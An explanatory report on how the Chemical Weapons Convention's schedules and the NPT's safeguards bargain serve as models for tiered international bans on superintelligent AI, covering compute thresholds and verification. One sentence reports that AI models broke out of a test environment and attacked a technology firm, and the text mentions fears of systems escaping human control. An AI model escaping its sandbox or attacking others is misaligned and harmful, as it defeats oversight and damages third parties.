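# The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models for tiered bans on AI

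## What a tiered ban is and why AI proposals look to two older treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons. According to the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to declare them or receive routine inspections. A laboratory could therefore make 50 grams of a nerve agent in a year for medical research without declaring the work to the treaty's inspectors. Making any amount of the same agent as a weapon would break the treaty.

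Stricter conditions apply between those two cases. To make more than 100 grams, a laboratory must get its government's approval, declare what it makes and admit inspectors. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total for all such purposes. A rule like this is a tiered ban. It forbids one category of activity outright and allows lesser activity under conditions that get stricter as the activity gets closer to the forbidden category.

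Under a total ban, by contrast, the laboratory could not make even its 50 grams. A licensing system permanently prohibits nothing, since any applicant who satisfies the regulator may proceed, much as a drug company may sell any drug that passes its trials. A cap limits how much of something a party may have but does not require the party to justify amounts under the limit. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, held each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. Real rules often combine these devices. For example, the CWC's one-tonne ceiling is a cap within a tiered ban.

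### The two treaties

The CWC opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. It has 193 parties. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified. A party may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any it has. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections. In July 2023 it announced that the parties had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. Much of its remaining work concerns ordinary industry. Parties send it yearly declarations of what their plants hold, make or plan to make, and its inspectors visit some of the sites.

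The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. About 191 states have joined, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The CWC puts every party under the same prohibition, but the NPT has two classes of member. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may not pass nuclear weapons to anyone, and all other parties may not make or acquire them. Those other parties also accept safeguards, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they keep access to civilian nuclear technology, an exchange called the peaceful-use bargain.

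AI policy writers draw on these two treaties because they also want to ban one thing while allowing most related activities. Even campaigners for a ban usually want this. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a worldwide prohibition but calls AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. The most detailed draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. It aims to halt the advance of AI capabilities while leaving today's applications in use. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's opening prohibition follows Article I of the NPT, and its procedures for settling disputes and for short-notice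 inspections follow the CWC. The draft also borrows from other sources, including START I and the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but the two treaties are the main models for its structure.

### Training, inference and computation

A chemical inspector weighs a substance, but it is less obvious what an AI inspector would measure. The measure used in most drafts depends on how developers build AI systems.

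An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a long list of numbers called model weights, and current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. In training, developers feed the model data while an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce an answer. Both run on AI chips, which are processors built to do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Writers on the subject usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, which MIRI estimates has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

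The arithmetic in a training run is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An H100 chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 of them, while 10,000 chips at full speed would need a little over a day. Real runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that mark, according to an estimate MIRI cites.

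Much of the debate depends on the fact that training a model takes far more hardware than inference, which means running the trained model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top openly published models come to around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. He concludes that governments would do far better to prevent the training than to track down the weights afterwards. He cautions that the sharp line between training and inference reflects how AI is built today and might blur.

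Computation is also easier to find than the other main drivers of AI progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists three: computation, data and algorithms (the methods that turn the other two into a working model). Data and algorithms are information, while computation takes physical chips, which are expensive and come from few places. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most important machines come from one company, ASML. Drafts therefore set compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. MIRI's draft, for instance, would ban new training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

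Scher and colleagues acknowledge that counting training operations is a stand-in for measuring capability. They would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they count operations because these are relatively easy to define and measure. Capability tests also require a model to test, and by then the system the ban was meant to prevent may already exist.

Training computation also becomes a less reliable stand-in for ability over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Barnett reports that the reduction is by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the low end, a level of ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and at the high end in a little over one. A training threshold also leaves out the computation that "reasoning" models use at inference, when they run for longer on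 a problem to do better at it.

Compute thresholds also differ from the CWC in using quantity to determine both what is banned and how closely everything else is inspected. Under the CWC, purpose determines what counts as a weapon, and quantity mostly determines how closely inspectors watch everything else.

### Why the question is live

In this debate, superintelligence means AI that surpasses humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would get the new name "super intelligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some outlets have adopted the name, so in texts written since then the term may refer to ordinary AI, as it does in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

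*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) included a draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The idea of an international limit on AI training reached a much wider public on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed signatories including the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Hinton, one of the scientists whose research made current AI possible. The number of signatures later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

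The statement is very short and covers only the top tier. It does not cover how to treat AI that is nearly superintelligent or how to check compliance. MIRI's draft of November 2025 was an attempt to fill these gaps, and national bills followed. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence at home and oblige the government to seek an international ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked such bills to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. Two weeks after Sobel, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in Washington, which has little chance of passing in the present Congress. It is roughly a tiered ban in domestic law. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules, and then require federal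 approval before any such system goes into use. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for violations and compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Over the same months, people inside the industry began to ask for a slower pace. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an article from February 2026, the British peer Hunt recalled that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the technology firm Hugging Face. In September, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within days, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk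 of Unaligned AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. A slowdown differs from a ban because it delays a technology without forbidding anyone to build it, and Miotti objects to the industry's proposal because delay would leave the danger of extinction unchanged.

Others reject the premise. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, from July 2026, calls the fear of runaway machines a science-fiction trope and favours government standards, testing and approval for the more powerful systems, which amounts to licensing with no forbidden tier. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In September he brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Later that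 autumn, at a summit in Barbados, UN chief António Guterres instead asked governments to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year.

### Three views and five disputed questions

Writers who take the treaties seriously as precedents, for or against, hold one of three views:

- Governments should ban superintelligence outright and license the AI that falls short of it, roughly as the CWC bans weapons and permits chemistry.
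- Governments that lead in AI should offer others access to it in return for inspection, on the pattern of the NPT's peaceful-use bargain.
- Neither treaty fits AI, and a regime copied from them would fail or do harm.

They disagree with each other on five questions:

- Can a treaty define the forbidden AI clearly enough that a developer knows in advance whether a project is lawful?
- Is there an amount of AI research so small that, like the 50 grams in the medical laboratory, it can safely go undeclared?
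- Does permitted use of AI bring a country closer to the banned thing, as a civilian uranium plant can bring one closer to a bomb?
- Can inspectors tell permitted from forbidden activity when both run on the same chips?
- Why would states join such a treaty, and what could the others do if one of them cheated?

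## How the Chemical Weapons Convention bans weapons and permits chemistry

A medical laboratory may make 50 grams of nerve agent because the CWC has separate rules for defining a weapon and for deciding whom to inspect. The treaty's articles define a weapon, and its annexes contain the detailed rules on reporting and inspection. The annexes are as legally binding as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A government that leaves a large plant out of its reports therefore breaks the treaty even if nobody at the plant makes a weapon.

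### The ban and the general purpose criterion

Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (the full text with its annexes) bans chemical weapons under all circumstances. It also forbids parties to make military preparations to use them, or to help or encourage anyone else to do what the treaty forbids. The ban has no exception for retaliation, so a party that suffers a chemical attack may not respond with chemical weapons.

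Article II defines chemical weapons, starting with broad definitions of toxic chemicals and their precursors. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can, through its action on life processes, cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. A precursor is any reactant used at any stage in making a toxic chemical. If the treaty banned everything these definitions cover, it would outlaw weedkiller, anaesthetics and much of the chemical industry.

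An exception narrows the definition. A toxic chemical or precursor is not a weapon if the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, and if the types and quantities held fit that purpose. Arms control specialists call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes fall under four heads:

- Peaceful purposes, such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine.
- Protective purposes, meaning work directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons.
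- Military purposes that do not depend on poisoning anyone. Some rocket fuels are highly toxic, for example, but an army uses them for thrust.
- Law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Chlorine shows how the criterion works. It appears on none of the treaty's lists of chemicals, and waterworks store it to disinfect drinking water. If a soldier loads it into a shell to gas a trench, it is a chemical weapon. Similarly, police may use tear gas on a riot, but Article I forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

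The words about types and quantities matter because intentions are hard to inspect. Suppose a government holds 300 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide and says it is for making plastics. Outsiders can ask which plastics plant uses hydrogen cyanide and how much it uses in a year. If the country has no such plant, or has one that uses two tonnes, the explanation fails and the stock is a weapon under Article II, even if none of it has been put into a shell. The definition covers chemicals, munitions and the equipment for firing them "together or separately", so a specially designed shell counts as a weapon even when it is empty.

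The treaty treats factories in a similar way. A chemical weapons production facility is, roughly, any plant designed, built or used since 1946 to make the most dangerous listed chemicals. The term also covers plants for any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year, so a state cannot avoid the rule by making an unlisted poison. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt. A party must destroy its weapons plants or, if the other parties approve, convert them to peaceful work. For ten years after a conversion, inspectors may enter the site at any time and inspect everything there.

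### The three schedules and the chemicals outside them

The general purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical, and no inspectorate could watch them all. The treaty's Annex on Chemicals therefore contains three lists, called schedules, that grade chemicals by danger and civilian usefulness. The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They only determine which chemicals governments must report and inspectors may check. The parties weigh several criteria when they place a chemical in a schedule, but these are guidelines that leave room for judgement.

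Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed, stockpiled or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk because of their toxicity or close chemical similarity to others on the list. It also covers precursors one production step away from a listed agent. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no use for permitted purposes. The nerve agent sarin is the standard example. Its entry includes a family of compounds with the same core structure and a range of side-chains, so a chemist cannot get around the list by adding an atom or two.

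A Schedule 2 chemical poses a significant risk, either because it is toxic enough to serve as a weapon or because it is an important ingredient of one, and industry does not make it in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a precursor of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks and dyes. Part A of the schedule lists toxic chemicals and Part B lists precursors. BZ, an incapacitating agent in Part A, has an asterisk and much lower thresholds than the rest.

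Schedule 3 lists chemicals that have been or could be used as weapons, but that industry may make in large commercial quantities. One of them, phosgene, killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for common plastics. The schedule has seventeen entries, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies.

Some reporting duties also cover unlisted chemicals. A government must declare any site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, meaning compounds of carbon, with a few exceptions. The threshold drops to 30 tonnes for a plant making any one organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. The treaty text gives no reason for singling out these elements, but sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. Sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons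 are exempt. Singapore Customs (2025) advises firms with multistep processes to examine each reaction, because a chemical that exists only midway through the process can count.

The table gives the rules by tier. Amounts are per year and cover only what a plant makes, except for Schedule 2, where they also cover what it processes or consumes.

| Tier | Government must declare | Open to routine inspection | Length of inspection | Trade with non-parties |
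|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | All production, except under 100 g in a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | Every declared facility | Set in an agreement for each facility | Banned |
| Schedule 2, BZ | Above 1 kg | Above 10 kg | Up to 96 hours | Banned |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Above 100 kg | Above 1 tonne | Up to 96 hours | Banned |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes | Up to 96 hours | Banned |
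| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | Up to 24 hours | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes in all at one site | Above 200 tonnes | Up to 24 hours | No special rule |
| Unlisted, with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | Above 200 tonnes | Up to 24 hours | No special rule |

An end-use certificate is a statement from the importing state that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and that it will not pass them on. It also lists the quantities, uses and final users.

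Inspections also become less demanding down the tiers, and notice gets longer. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors take samples and have a right to see records that bear on whether anyone has diverted the chemical. Under the looser Schedule 3 rules, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors see records only if they and the host government agree that this would help, and may send samples to an outside laboratory only with the government's consent. For routine inspections, the American Code of Federal Regulations (2015) allows for 24 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country for Schedule 1. For Schedule 2 it allows for 48 hours before the team arrives at the plant, and for the lower tiers 120 hours.

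The OPCW also selects sites for inspection differently across the tiers. Every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold gets an initial visit, when inspectors assess its risk to decide how often to return. The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 and unlisted sites at random, weighting the choice by geography and by what it knows about each site. The treaty caps these random visits to each party at three plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared in the two groups, up to a maximum of 20 a year. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight visits a year. The ceiling of 20 applies from 340 sites upward, so in a country with 1,000 sites inspectors would visit about one in fifty each year.

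At every tier, these industrial inspections aim to check that nobody at the site is making a Schedule 1 chemical outside the rules. An inspector may spend a day at a plastics plant mainly for this purpose.

### How a state may lawfully make Schedule 1 chemicals

Schedule 1 is the tier closest to the ban, but the treaty still permits some work with its chemicals, in steps that each have their own limit. Part VI of the Verification Annex, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out these limits.

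Parties may make or hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This list is narrower than the general one in Article II, which also includes industry and agriculture. A company could not lawfully use sarin as an industrial raw material, for example, even if doing so were profitable. Parties must also strictly limit the types and quantities to what the permitted purposes can justify.

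Each party's one-tonne limit covers all its Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and the party may not acquire more than one tonne in a year. Imports count toward the limit, as does agent that a state withdraws from old weapons stocks for its protective research.

**The single small-scale facility.** As a rule, all production must take place at one state-approved facility. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the combined volume of vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines may not run continuously. These limits make it slow and awkward to produce a military stockpile, but they don't enforce the one-tonne ceiling by themselves. A litre of liquid agent weighs about a kilogram, so a few dozen batches in 500 litres of vessels could exceed a tonne, even with a lot of solvent in the mix. Inspectors therefore also check the quantities, and on-site instruments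 monitor the facility between visits.

A state may approve two kinds of production elsewhere. One facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, and any number of facilities may each make between 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. These facilities must also declare their work and accept inspection.

**Laboratories under 100 grams.** The 100-gram exemption for research, medical and pharmaceutical work applies to each laboratory separately, and the treaty does not limit the number of laboratories. In principle, thousands of them could each make 90 grams before the country reached its one-tonne ceiling. The ban still applies to these laboratories, so a student who makes five grams of sarin to poison someone has made a chemical weapon, even if the reporting rules exempt that amount.

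The exemption also lifts only the duties of declaration and inspection, so the rules on transfers still apply. A laboratory that sends even a gram of a Schedule 1 chemical abroad may send it only to another party to the treaty, and both governments must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead. The recipient country may not send it on to a third country. The parties have since relaxed the notice period in one case. For shipments of five milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a natural poison, for medical or diagnostic use, notice may arrive as late as the shipment.

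### Why protective work gets stricter treatment

Protective work means making a poison to defend people against it, such as by testing whether a gas mask stops it. The treaty restricts this more tightly than medical work in three ways. Protective production has no 100-gram exemption, so a defence laboratory must declare even one gram. Outside the single small-scale facility, a country may have only one protective facility, but it may approve any number of medical and research facilities. Finally, a government must identify the protective facility as such and declare its production methods, which the 10-kilogram medical facilities do not have to report.

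The treaty text doesn't explain the difference, but the most plausible inference is that a protective programme and a weapons programme look alike in their early stages. Both make the agents that armies would expect to meet in battle, probably in a military laboratory, and both test how those agents spread and what stops them. An inspector who found 50 grams of VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, in a cancer clinic would be suspicious. The same inspector would expect to find it in a defence laboratory, so the amount reveals much less about the purpose there. This makes the general purpose criterion harder to apply to protective work, so it makes sense to ask for more information about that work.

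Cost may also have played a part. Medical and university laboratories are numerous and most will never handle a nerve agent, while a country usually has few laboratories that test military protection, so strict rules for them cost little. Governments also report on their protective work as a whole, and the manual for these reports, OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), has a section on national protective programmes.

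### A university, a defence laboratory and a factory

Suppose a university chemist wants 20 grams of sarin a year to study how it disables an enzyme in nerve cells. Research is a permitted purpose, and the quantity is justified if her experiments need that much. Because the amount is under 100 grams, her government does not have to declare it to the OPCW, and her lab is not routinely inspected. She may send a sample to a colleague in France if both governments give the OPCW 30 days' notice, but she may not send one to Egypt, which has not joined the treaty.

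If her project grows and she needs 150 grams, her government must approve her laboratory and declare it at least 180 days before the work begins. American facilities must file 200 days ahead, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, so that officials have time to pass the papers on. Her government must also reach an agreement with the OPCW on how the laboratory will be inspected. Each year it must report what she made and, before the next year starts, what she plans to make. Inspectors check that she makes no other Schedule 1 chemical, that the quantities match both her declaration and her needs, and that none of the sarin has gone elsewhere.

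If the army offers to pay for the work because it wants an antidote for soldiers, it is less clear whether the exemption applies. An antidote is both medicine and protection against chemical weapons, and Part VI has no test for classifying work that serves both purposes. If her government classes the project as protective, she loses the exemption even at 20 grams.

A state defence laboratory that wants 50 grams of VX to test mask filters, a plainly protective purpose, may make the agent itself only if it is the country's single small-scale facility or its one approved protective facility. Otherwise, it has to get the VX from one of them, and the producer must declare the shipment with the quantity, recipient and purpose. The protective facility can make up to 10 kilograms a year, and the government declares all of it, along with the production method.

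The third case is a chemical company that makes triethanolamine, which is used in many cosmetics and listed on Schedule 3 as a precursor. If the company makes 25 tonnes a year, its output only adds to the national totals that the government reports. At 150 tonnes, the government must declare the plant site's name, owner and address, the purposes of production, and an output range (here, "30 to 200 tonnes"). At 300 tonnes, the site can also be randomly selected for a one-day inspection, with five days' notice. The company can sell to a customer in Egypt if the Egyptian government provides an end-use certificate.

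The same company then starts to make 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. This is a Schedule 2 precursor, so the duties begin at one tonne, and the declaration must give the actual amounts and the plant's production capacity. If output rose to 12 tonnes, the plant would be due an initial inspection within a year, lasting up to four days. The company cannot sell thiodiglycol to Egypt, even with a certificate. If it stops making the chemical, the government must still declare the site if output passed the threshold in any of the previous three years. This makes it harder to produce a large amount in one season and then escape monitoring.

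According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection begins with a briefing from the plant, which lasts no more than three hours and covers the layout, the main activities, safety and the confidentiality rules. The inspectors then have a right to unimpeded access within their mandate and may question staff and examine records. They have the privileges and immunities of diplomats.

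### How the rules reach private firms

The treaty binds states, but companies and universities do nearly all the chemistry in these examples. Article VII therefore requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. The criminal law must also apply to the country's citizens abroad. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* presents this duty as a defence against chemical terrorism, since national courts can then use domestic law to try someone who plans an attack.

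Each party must also set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and the other parties and, in practice, collects the information for the declarations. In India, for instance, plants fill in forms that the National Authority must send to the OPCW by 31 March for past activity and before 1 November for planned activity, according to the authority's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. British firms that make or trade listed chemicals report to the UK authority for the national totals. The UK government says that such a report does not automatically make a company subject to OPCW inspection.

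The national laws vary in form. Australia's 1994 statute (Australian Government, 1994) requires permits for some facilities and notifications from others, and it gives national inspectors powers to check compliance, so the government can catch problems before an international team arrives. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Indian Kanoon, 2000) covers Indian citizens abroad and the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies. Most of it came into force only in July 2005, eight years after the treaty did. Kiribati, a Pacific island state with hardly any chemical industry, also has a law (PacLII), and its list of permitted purposes begins with the treaty's own words.

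Domestic rules can differ in ways that matter to exporters. The treaty generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a listed chemical and leaves the details to guidelines. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that administers the American rules, has companies count a Schedule 3 chemical in a mixture for their trade reports only if it makes up at least 80 per cent. In Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, the exemption stops at 30 per cent, according to Économie Wallonie's *Schedule 3 products*. A drum containing 50 per cent of such a chemical could therefore count toward Wallonia's figures but not the American ones. The discrepancy is small compared with the thresholds for plants, but it makes it harder to match one country's exports against another's imports.

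A more serious weakness of the arrangement is that the OPCW mostly sees sites that governments have found. Routine inspectors choose among declared sites, and a government cannot declare plants it does not know about. The drafters expected some governments to struggle with this, and a party may ask the OPCW to help compile its list of chemical plants. If a government hides a plant on purpose, another party can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site.

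### Why the ban follows purpose and the inspections follow risk

The main strength of this design is that the ban covers any toxic chemical held as a weapon, even an unlisted one. If the treaty had prohibited only the chemicals on its schedules, every poison missing from the schedules would have been a lawful weapon, and chemists can invent new poisons faster than 193 governments can agree on amendments. The parties did not change the schedules until 2019, when they added Novichok nerve agents, but holding a Novichok as a weapon had been illegal since the treaty came into force. The amendment added a duty to declare these agents and open their production to inspection.

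A ban based only on purpose, with no schedules, would have failed for a different reason. Inspectors would have had to treat a swimming-pool supplier and a nerve-agent laboratory as equally suspect, or choose between them without agreed criteria, and industry probably would not have accepted either. The thresholds place most of the burden on activities where diversion would do the most harm. A few grams of sarin for testing masks get more attention than 25 tonnes of triethanolamine for face cream, and most people who handle toxic chemicals never hear from the OPCW.

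The drawback is that the ban covers much more than the inspections do. A state that filled shells with chlorine would break the treaty, but no routine inspection looks for chlorine, so other parties would have to find out some other way. Once they did, they could still appeal to the treaty. If an AI treaty banned only training above a fixed number of FLOP, other states would have no rule to appeal to when a dangerous system was trained just below that number, because the training would be legal as well as unobserved.

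## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanges peaceful use for inspection

The NPT is much shorter than the CWC. Its text, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, has eleven articles and no annexes. It contains no schedules, thresholds or definition of a nuclear weapon. The IAEA and groups of exporting countries supplied nearly all the numbers later, so most of the tiers in the nuclear system are outside the treaty.

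### What the nuclear states and the others promise

The treaty reserves nuclear-weapon status for states that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so no state beyond the five that have it can ever gain it. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear state, which would mean giving up its weapons.

Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, or to help a non-nuclear state make or acquire them. The ban on help does not apply between nuclear-weapon states, so the United States can lawfully assist Britain with its warheads.

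In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise in turn not to acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive device, or to seek help in making them. The article does not mention uranium or plutonium, and it does not define when work on a device becomes manufacture.

Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. It also bars every party, nuclear or not, from supplying a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process or produce it, unless safeguards will cover the material. The safeguards must avoid hampering the parties' economic and technological development.

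Article IV protects the civilian use of nuclear energy and provides for the exchange of technology. Article V, now obsolete, provided for sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, and no inspectorate checks compliance with it. Non-nuclear states have much firmer obligations, since each one that joins must start negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it joins and bring it into force within 18 months. The non-nuclear states also gave up a source of leverage in 1995, when the parties agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely instead of for a further fixed period.

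The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but each has a voluntary agreement that lets the IAEA choose sites to inspect from a list of civilian facilities the state provides. They do not cover weapons work. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), one aim of the agreements was to calm fears that inspections would put the nuclear industries of states without nuclear weapons at a commercial disadvantage.

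### Whether Article IV includes a right to enrich uranium

Article IV rules out any reading of the treaty that would take away the parties' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The right covers research, production and use, and every party has it on equal terms. This wording treats the right as something states already had, rather than something the treaty grants. States must exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a reactor programme that serves as cover for a bomb has no protection.

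Under the second paragraph of Article IV, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and have the right to take part in it. Parties able to do so must also cooperate in developing nuclear energy, with particular regard to the needs of poorer regions. The paragraph does not specify amounts or technologies, and the word "possible" leaves suppliers a lot of discretion.

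The hardest cases are enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs typically use around 90 per cent, and an enrichment plant can in principle produce both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon. IAEA safeguards rules from the 1960s, which predate the NPT and are reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), describe peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of material for weapons.

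Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments disagree about whether it covers them. Iran and many developing countries hold that "production" of nuclear energy includes making the fuel. American officials have denied this. In 2013 Wendy Sherman, then the chief American negotiator with Iran, told senators that Article IV does not mention a right to enrichment.

The treaty's wording gives considerable support to the claim that non-nuclear states may enrich uranium. Article III allows suppliers to provide these states with equipment for producing "special fissionable material" under certain conditions. The IAEA's founding statute defines that term to include plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The conditions would be pointless if non-nuclear states could never lawfully produce such material. State practice also supports the claim, since Japan, Germany,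 the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium as non-nuclear parties. In July 1968 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate that enrichment in a peaceful programme would not necessarily breach Article II if it was under safeguards.

Opponents of a right to enrich uranium can reply that a country can run reactors on imported fuel, so a right to nuclear energy need not include every way of supplying it. They can also cite Article IV's condition that nuclear activity be peaceful. It is harder to believe that an enrichment plant is peaceful if the country has no reactors to feed or has already hidden nuclear work from inspectors. The UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006, so a binding resolution can at least override whatever right exists.

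Much of the disagreement comes from using "right" to mean both that the treaty permits enrichment and that other states must accommodate it. The text is fairly strong evidence that safeguarded enrichment does not in itself break the treaty, but weak evidence that anyone must sell a country an enrichment plant or that other states may not require it to forgo one as a condition of trade. The NPT sets no limits on enrichment comparable to the CWC's limits on sarin production.

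### What safeguards cover

Each non-nuclear party signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Most of the procedures do not apply to material in mines and ore-processing plants. Full safeguards begin when uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel.

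Inspections aim for the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, inspectors do not have to prove that a state is building a bomb, only that material has left peaceful use and the government cannot account for it.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. This differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, because it allows for losses in manufacture. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built the factories, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear components.

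| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unused fuel, oxides or scrap | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
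| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA's detection goals, listed in its 2001 glossary, set the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its discovery. They were the default for countries where the agency had not ruled out hidden nuclear work. The agency has since moved towards inspection plans for each country, based partly on how that country could acquire bomb material.

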